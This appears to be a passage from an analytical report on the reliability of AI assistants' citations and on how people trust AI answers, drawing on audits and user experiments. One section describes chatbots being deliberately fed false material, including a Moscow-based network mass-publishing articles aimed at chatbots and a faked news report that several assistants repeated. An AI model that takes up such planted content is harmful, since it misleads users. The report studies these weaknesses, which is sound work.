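Assistants' sources look best on health questions. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions in January 2026, requested links each time, and classified the 615 sources it gave. Established institutions, a category that included hospitals, government agencies, journals and Wikipedia, supplied 75.7% of them. Commercial health sites and individual practices' websites supplied the rest. Ten organisations accounted for 52.8% of all citations, led by Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic.

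The pages themselves gave readers much less basis for trust. Almost two-thirds (64.7%) showed no author, and only 7.0% named an author with credentials. Most listed no references, and 40.7% either dated from before 2020 or had no date. A reader could still trust a page from the Mayo Clinic, but she would be trusting the institution, because the page might not show who wrote it or when.

Where such signs existed, they were often less common on pages from the most authoritative publishers. A statement that a medical professional had reviewed the page appeared on 71.1% of commercial pages, but on only 13.4% of government pages and 11.4% of journal articles. Journals have their own review system and don't need to say so on every article. Someone who followed the standard advice to look for a reviewer's name would therefore tend to prefer commercial sites to journals. Only 13.3% of pages from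 medical institutions listed references, compared with 19.2% from professional practices and all encyclopedia pages.

Jacques and colleagues didn't check whether the pages were correct or whether they supported ChatGPT's answers. They cite earlier research that found 50% to 90% of language models' health answers were not fully supported by the sources cited in those answers. An assistant can apparently cite reputable publishers and still make claims that their pages don't contain.

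Agreement between assistants is also weaker evidence when they rely on the same few publishers. If two assistants give the same medical answer and both cite the Mayo Clinic, their agreement offers some protection against misreading, but none against an error on the clinic's page.

### Pages written for assistants to find

A publisher's reputation is useful only if people can't easily fake it or get round it. The hot-dog champion in the first section got round it in a day with one blog post, presumably because nobody else had written about the contest he had invented. Doing this takes more effort on a subject that others have covered. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, the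 network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers.

Some fabricated reports imitate a real outlet to exploit its reputation. Euronews (2025) describes one that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and claimed that the Moldovan parliamentary leader Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It included AI-generated audio in Grosu's voice. Six assistants, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also reports that models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations. A domain rating can protect against this if somebody checks the exact web address, but a reader who recognises only the name and logo will give the fake the real outlet's rating.

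More recent tests are fairly encouraging about false stories that have already attracted attention. In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and were less likely to leave a falsehood wholly unchallenged than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results, although Google's still debunked most of the stories it was asked about.

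NPR also provides rare evidence on whether bad sources go with wrong answers. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. But each chatbot answered only 30 questions, so there can't have been many failures to compare, and NPR reports the pattern for Claude alone. Overall, the AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did.

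Audits like this can become less informative once the companies have seen them. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. If someone repeated the same 30 questions, the scores might improve more than the systems had improved overall.

All the false stories in NPR's test had already been debunked, at least by NewsGuard. From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, questioned several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. After publication, some models gave corrected answers that cited Full Fact's article. For example, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window gave the right answer once the fact check was online.

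Others stayed wrong, and one correction introduced a new error. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Google objected that the charity had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

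Even so, the corrections suggest that assistants succeed in debunking claims partly because they find that someone else has already debunked them. In a working paper that NPR cites, assistants likewise gave inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Tests built from debunked claims will therefore tend to overstate how reliable assistants are on claims that nobody has yet checked.

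### Correct answers without full support

The Oumi audit of Google's AI Overviews, mentioned in the first section, is unusual because it measured correctness and support in the same answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two rounds, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

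| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 39% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 52% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

(The October column combines two published percentages, which may not cover exactly the same overviews.)

The February version was better for readers who never open the links, because it gave fewer wrong answers. It was worse for readers who check every statement against the linked pages and believe only the overviews that pass, because fewer correct overviews passed that check.

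An overview is fully supported only if every claim in it has backing, not just the answer to the question, so longer overviews are less likely to qualify. If each claim has a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, an overview with four claims is fully supported 66% of the time and one with eight claims 43% of the time. Longer overviews could have produced much of the fall. Webb, who wrote Oumi's account, suggests instead that newer models which reason before answering may add more unsupported material. He reports the share of individual claims that were supported only for the newer model, where it was 67%.

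The table does not show how many of the wrong answers were fully supported, and that determines how useful support is as a proxy for correctness. If none were, every fully supported overview in February was correct. If wrong answers were fully supported as often as right ones, a fully supported overview was 91% likely to be correct, the same as any other. The truth is probably much nearer the first case, because an overview that misreads its source has at least one unsupported claim, the answer itself. For example, when asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

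A lack of full support is a much weaker signal. Of every 100 overviews, 61 lacked full support. Even if these included all the wrong ones, 52 of the 61 (85%) were correct. Webb's headline calls half of AI Overviews "untrustworthy", but this does not mean that half were likely to be wrong.

### How far to trust the Oumi figures

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and that its questions don't represent ordinary searches. It prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points. This answers the complaint about errors well, but not the complaint about ordinary searches, because the corrected version contains the same kind of question.

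Neither complaint weakens the support figures much. Whether a linked page contains a sentence doesn't depend on the answer key, although overviews from people's ordinary searches might be better or worse supported.

A bigger concern is that Oumi compared the overviews with the particular passages that Google's links often lead to, rather than with whole pages. A claim supported two paragraphs further down could have counted as unsupported, even though a reader who opened the page would have found the support. Oumi also dropped overviews if any of their links didn't lead to a passage it could find.

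NPR mentions a paper from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine claims in AI Overviews were unsupported, compared with one in three in Oumi's study. Most of the unsupported claims it found had no citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. The two studies may have used different questions and definitions of support, and there is no good way to choose between their figures without a shared set of overviews. Together they suggest that between a tenth and a third of the claims in an overview lack support.

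Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a service for building custom AI models, which Webb's post advertises, and the checker that found the unsupported claims is an Oumi product. The company hadn't released that version of the checker, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test. The New York Times asked for the study, and the figures don't flatter Oumi enough to look invented, but an independent repetition would be more useful than another test by Oumi.

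People reviewed the checker's verdicts by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. That 3% must refer to single claims, since one overview in 25 would be 4%. Small error rates matter because one rejected claim fails an overview. If a checker wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, an overview with ten supported claims would fail 26% of the time. Based on Webb's figures, the checker seems to have made the opposite mistake and missed some unsupported claims, but 25 overviews are too few to be sure.

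### What journalists and fact-checkers found

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the largest study of AI assistants' answers to news questions, and the BBC led it. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025). They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

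Judging from these percentages alone, bad sourcing could be anything from useless to very informative as a warning of inaccuracy. The 31% and 20% add up to 51%, so if every serious problem counted towards the 45%, at least 6% of answers had both kinds. If exactly 6% did, major inaccuracies were about as common among badly sourced answers (6 out of 31, or 19%) as among the others (14 out of 69, or 20%). If instead every seriously inaccurate answer was also badly sourced, 65% of badly sourced answers (20 out of 31) were seriously inaccurate, and none of the others were.

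The results describe assistants as they were in 2025. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. This was more than twice the rate of any other assistant, but Google has since replaced the model several times. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they compete with assistants for readers and are pressing regulators to act. Outside raters would therefore be useful too, but professional journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer misrepresents the news.

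A year later, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported on a different kind of test, in which the charity asked assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, lists the assistants as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

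Many of the answers were accurate, and no assistant repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But assistants sometimes gave old information as if it were current, or didn't recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Assistants attributed information to sources unevenly, and in a handful of cases an assistant gave materially different answers on different occasions.

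A reliable source can lead to a wrong answer if it is out of date or applies to a different place. An old government page may have an excellent rating and fully support an answer that is wrong because the rule has changed. Likewise, a page about prescription charges in England can be accurate and still mislead a patient in Wales, where prescriptions are free. A rating of the publisher can't detect either problem, and a checker that compares the answer with the page will report full support.

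Daily repetition makes Full Fact's benchmark better at measuring consistency than accuracy. Ten weeks of daily questions give about 1,540 answers per assistant, but they cover only 22 questions. An assistant that got all 22 right every day could still be wrong on as many as 13% of similar questions, at 95% confidence. The repetition does show that an assistant's answer can depend on the day, which one-off tests miss. A user who asks an important question again the next day may catch such an error but, as with repeated answers on the same day, will miss a mistake that the assistant makes every time.

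### Newer audits and their headline figures

Audits from 2026 have produced very different failure rates, partly because they count different things. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, but it tested only ten claims, all on controversial news topics. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. The chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time.

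The 90% includes failures on bias and sources as well as factual errors. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sources. The 36% is still high, but it includes every answer with any error in it, a stricter standard than Oumi's test of a single fact. A reader comparing assistants across audits needs to know whether a "failure" is a false answer, a false detail, or a true answer with a poor link.

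Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a still harder test. Fifteen models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. They did poorly even with web search, but did better when researchers supplied selected evidence. Some of the failures must be disagreements about degree, since two careful people could easily give the same claim adjacent ratings. The improvement with selected evidence suggests that finding the right pages was a large part of the difficulty.

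### Links that the reader doesn't open

A link on its own is poor evidence that an answer is right, because assistants with web search attach links to both right and wrong answers. The first section showed that even links to Facebook were almost as common in Oumi's correct overviews as in its wrong ones. Links seem to make people trust an answer more, though, which the next section examines.

If the reader recognises the publisher's name, the answer is less likely to come from a propaganda site or a joke, and on health questions most of the publishers will be reputable. But the reader still relies on the assistant to have read the page correctly and cited it for the right claim. Going by the audits above, assistants fail to do this for between a tenth and a third of claims, depending on the assistant and on how the auditors define support. Those claims can still be true, as the 52% of overviews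 that were correct without full support show.

### Pages that the reader opens but can't judge

A reader who opens the page can look for the claim, check the date and see whether the page is about the right place, even if she knows nothing about the subject. Those checks would have been enough to catch the errors about the Little River and Yo-Yo Ma, as well as many of the outdated answers that Full Fact found. She still can't tell whether the page itself is right.

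How much she gains depends on where the assistant's errors come from. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 90 of which are right, the linked pages support 70 of those on the point she asked about, and she decides to believe only supported answers.

| | Most errors are misreadings | Most errors come from false pages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 2 | 8 |
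| Chance that an accepted answer is wrong | 3% | 10% |

In the first case, opening the links cuts her risk of error from 10% to 3%, but she also stops believing 20 right answers. In the second, she stops believing the same 20 answers and her risk of error does not fall. Misreadings are probably the larger problem on well-documented subjects, where good pages exist and the assistant only has to report them accurately. On obscure or newly contested subjects, there may be only one page, and whoever wrote it may have been careless or dishonest.

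Comparing the answer with the linked page does not expose a fake like the Digi24 report. The page supported the claim about Grosu, looked like a real news outlet's work and included a recording. A reader who didn't know Romanian media would have had no reason to find the web address odd. A better check would have been to find Digi24's own website through a separate search and look for the story there.

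## Experiments on people who cannot check the answer

A link or an explanation helps only if people use it well. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI answers that they can't easily check and recording which ones they believe. In other experiments, people see how an AI did on one question and then say how they expect it to do on another.

### What people infer from one answer

A user who has seen an assistant answer one question has to guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes these guesses with a "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), which is how likely a person thinks model f is to answer question x correctly after seeing its response to question x′.

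Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests and covered subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

People kept their first estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They took most of the later pairs from the ones BERT predicted would do so, and collected 18,972 examples this way.

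On 492 new pairs, BERT scored an AUC of 0.81 at predicting whether people's beliefs would change, where 0.5 is chance. A rule based only on whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60, and GPT-4 scored 0.64. So people generalise in a fairly regular way. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs 46% of the time and a right one 32%. For example, it predicted that a right answer to an easy question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would lower it.

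This way of generalising can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve advanced problems will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too, and so get more wrong answers than she would from a model she uses only for arithmetic. Real models fail in similar ways. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one football player ended up after several position swaps, then got an almost identical question about a teammate wrong.

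Vafa and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' real answers. GPT-4 scored best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right. It scored worst for users who required 99%, at 0.379 compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how people judge a model's wrong answers, and making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score. The scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%.

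People seem to be better at predicting what other people know than what language models know. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues collected answers to high-school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles from 15 people and from language models. Other participants saw one answer and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. They knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Human sources were right more often when participants were more confident that they would be, but this link was much less clear for language models.

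The experiment didn't test why, but one plausible reason is that we learn at school that a person who can do hard problems can nearly always do the easy ones. Participants couldn't tell which kind of source they were judging, so they had to use one rule for both, and that rule fitted people better than models. But the comparison covered only two subjects, and the models are now old.

### How quickly people change their minds

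Later experiments let people see more than one answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 points higher than others' started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

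Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since errors on different subjects can share a cause. Their other main result was that, within a task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. This is harder to defend as sensible behaviour. Suppose a user expects 70% accuracy, and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. She then sees ten more, of which only five are right. Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 60%, but someone who moves half as far would stop at 65%.

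*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much money people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants, all American adults, first saw the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were failures. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

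Bids fell by only 6 cents as the failure rate rose from 10% to 50%. To someone who expected the same success rate to continue and didn't mind risk, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool. But the small drop in bids also fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

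Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, broadly in line with BERT's predictions. But the bids differed by about one cent, which could easily be chance. In a study they cite by Raux and Dreyfuss, people estimated an AI's accuracy to be lower after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one. In the diagram experiment, too, the difficulty of the failed tasks affected how useful participants said they expected AI to be. Failures on easy tasks may therefore affect what people say about an AI more than what they will pay to use it.

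### Citations that nobody looks at

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. Each participant got answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some saw links to relevant search results, while others saw links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number and showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

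Answers with citations got higher ratings than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the detailed results are less clear. Random citations earned lower ratings than relevant ones, and the only direct comparison with uncited answers covers random citations that participants had checked. Answers with those citations averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

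Participants checked fewer than one in ten of the answers that had citations. When they didn't check, they couldn't have known whether the links were relevant, so any extra trust must have come from the citation numbers alone. This makes the abstract's claim plausible but the lower ratings for random citations puzzling. Either participants gave much lower ratings to the few answers they checked, or the groups differed by chance.

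People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the theory that we monitor those we don't trust, which would mean that doubt led people to check. But checking could also cause doubt, if the cited web address looks irrelevant. Participants chose when to check, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

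In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people end up with more right answers, which trust ratings don't show. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions with two possible answers, which fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (They don't, because echidnas also lay eggs.) When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones, presumably because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. We shouldn't expect the same result on ordinary questions.

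The first two columns of figures below are the results. The last two, calculated from those results, show how often participants would have been right overall if Theta had been right 50% or 90% of the time and participants had accepted its answers at the same rates.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when Theta was right | Accepted when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 90% of the time |
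|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good proxy should. However, the sources were real, mostly accurate pages, and Kim and colleagues warn that junk links might do harm.

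Participants did best with sources alone when the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, they would have done better with both sources and an explanation, because they would have rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. They would have done better still by believing every answer, which would have made them right 90% of the time. Experiments with a very unreliable AI are good for studying how people detect errors, but they overstate how much scepticism helps with a good assistant.

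Explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time when a correct answer came without an explanation, but only 28% of the time when it came with one. The figures were similar for wrong answers, where a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Looking for contradictions is one of the few checks that require no knowledge of the subject. However, the contradictions arose by accident in three of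 the 12 wrong explanations, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

### Length and expressed doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

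Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues distinguish two gaps between readers and the model. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' confidence in an answer and the model's. If the model's internal confidence is 60% and readers' confidence averages 80%, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the model's explanations to match its internal confidence.

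This is one of the more hopeful results for people who can't check an answer, because it gives them information the model has and they lack. It can't make them better informed than the model, and faithful wording will also pass on a model's high confidence in mistakes it repeats.

### When people can't work out the answer

Kim and colleagues' participants could open links, and people in everyday life can usually search the web. Palod and colleagues tried to remove such help in the entrance-exam experiment described in the first section. They chose problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve.

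Each of the five conditions had 25 people. Everyone saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against the answer. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

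The main measure is false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were in fact wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, her false trust is 40%. The measure leaves out right answers that people reject, so someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, scores a perfect 0%. The table therefore also gives the share of all judgments that were correct.

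| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Although Palod and colleagues write that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, their own figures show that false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they had recruited people with limited knowledge for every condition, so this can't explain why false trust was higher in one condition than in the others.

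The summary helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although the paper describes arguments for and against as the only format that did both. People who saw the summary accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for those who saw only the answer. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, at 54.0%.

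None of these differences is large enough to rely on. Participants in each condition made about 200 judgments and accepted at least 115 answers. Even if every judgment were independent, two conditions would have to differ by about 13 points in false trust, or 10 points in correct judgments, for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The largest gaps in the table are 6.4 and 6.6 points. Arguments for and against may well be the best format, but an experiment would need several times as many people to show it.

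Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem at all most closely resemble users who can't check an answer. When shown only the answer, they judged correctly 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Their accuracy rose to 51.2% with an argument for the answer, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with full reasoning. False trust in this group was also lowest with full reasoning, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% with arguments on both sides. Because these groups are smaller, their results are even more likely to reflect chance, but they don't support the idea that showing the reasoning harms the people who depend on it most.

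People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments afterwards, and only 56.5% of the AI's actual reasoning. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged correctly more often when they didn't (66.7% of the time, compared with 55.8%). Reasoning that is hard to follow may be a useful warning, since a model could well produce a confusing account of a problem it has difficulty solving.

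False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and participants' acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 7% with arguments for and against. Of every 100 answers, participants who saw arguments for and against would accept about five wrong ones and reject 29 right ones.

### Other tests of explanations

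*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 320 people and a somewhat different task. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income, from a table of facts about the person. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

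People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their own predictions were no more accurate. Much of the extra reliance seems to have been on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style slowed people down and was no more effective than the neutral one, perhaps because they noticed it was trying to persuade them. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, unlike people who cannot check the answer. Since explanations didn't improve accuracy even with this feedback, they seem unlikely to improve it without feedback, although predicting exam results is very different from looking up a fact.

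An earlier fact-checking experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also tested arguments on both sides, with 16 people in each condition. When participants who had some form of help misjudged a claim, their confidence still averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants were less confident with arguments for and against a claim than with retrieved passages, whether their judgments were right or wrong. Some of the benefit of hearing both sides may therefore come from general caution, which helps when an assistant is unreliable but is a drawback when it is good.

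### Reported trust and observed reliance

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often people said they would use AI for a task with how often people actually did. Actual use differed significantly from predicted use on eight of 12 easy tasks, and was mostly higher. Almost nobody planned to ask AI for another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day it would be two days after Monday. These tasks measure use rather than trust, and their answers are easy to check. Still, surveys that ask people when they would rely on AI may underestimate how often they do.

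Confidence and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a bare wrong answer cut the share of people who accepted it from 78.2% to 68.2%, but raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. A questionnaire alone would have missed the drop in acceptance and shown only that sources made people more confident on questions they mostly got wrong.

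Trust ratings also depend on things that have little to do with reliability. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. They suspect that people word political questions to fit what they already believe. A familiar brand might also raise trust, but these experiments can't show how much, because Vafa and colleagues named no model and Theta is fictional.

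How often people check sources is easier to observe, although researchers count different actions as checking.

| Experiment | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Clicking a link | 25.8% of answers with links |
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Clicking a link | 63.8% |

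The lowest figure uses the most generous definition of checking, since it counts moving the mouse over a citation number, which reveals only a web address. The highest comes from a preliminary study in which 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and being watched probably made them more careful. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. All these people were doing paid tasks, and someone with a worrying medical question might check much more often.

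An assistant that expresses doubt may encourage people to check its answers. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people opened the source 70% of the time when an answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. But this was a pilot study with six participants, and some of its figures are strange. They imply that people who hadn't opened the source accepted about 99% of answers with irrelevant citations and 62% of answers with relevant ones, even though they couldn't have known whether a citation was relevant without opening it.

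After opening a source, participants in Sohn and colleagues' study accepted 58% of answers with a relevant citation and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. This shows that they noticed whether the page supported the answer. Half of the answers were wrong, but the researchers don't report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell whether participants distinguished between them.

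Kim and colleagues report that when Theta was wrong and participants clicked a link, they gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the pages may explain only part of the difference. Although the linked pages were mostly accurate, participants who opened them still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.
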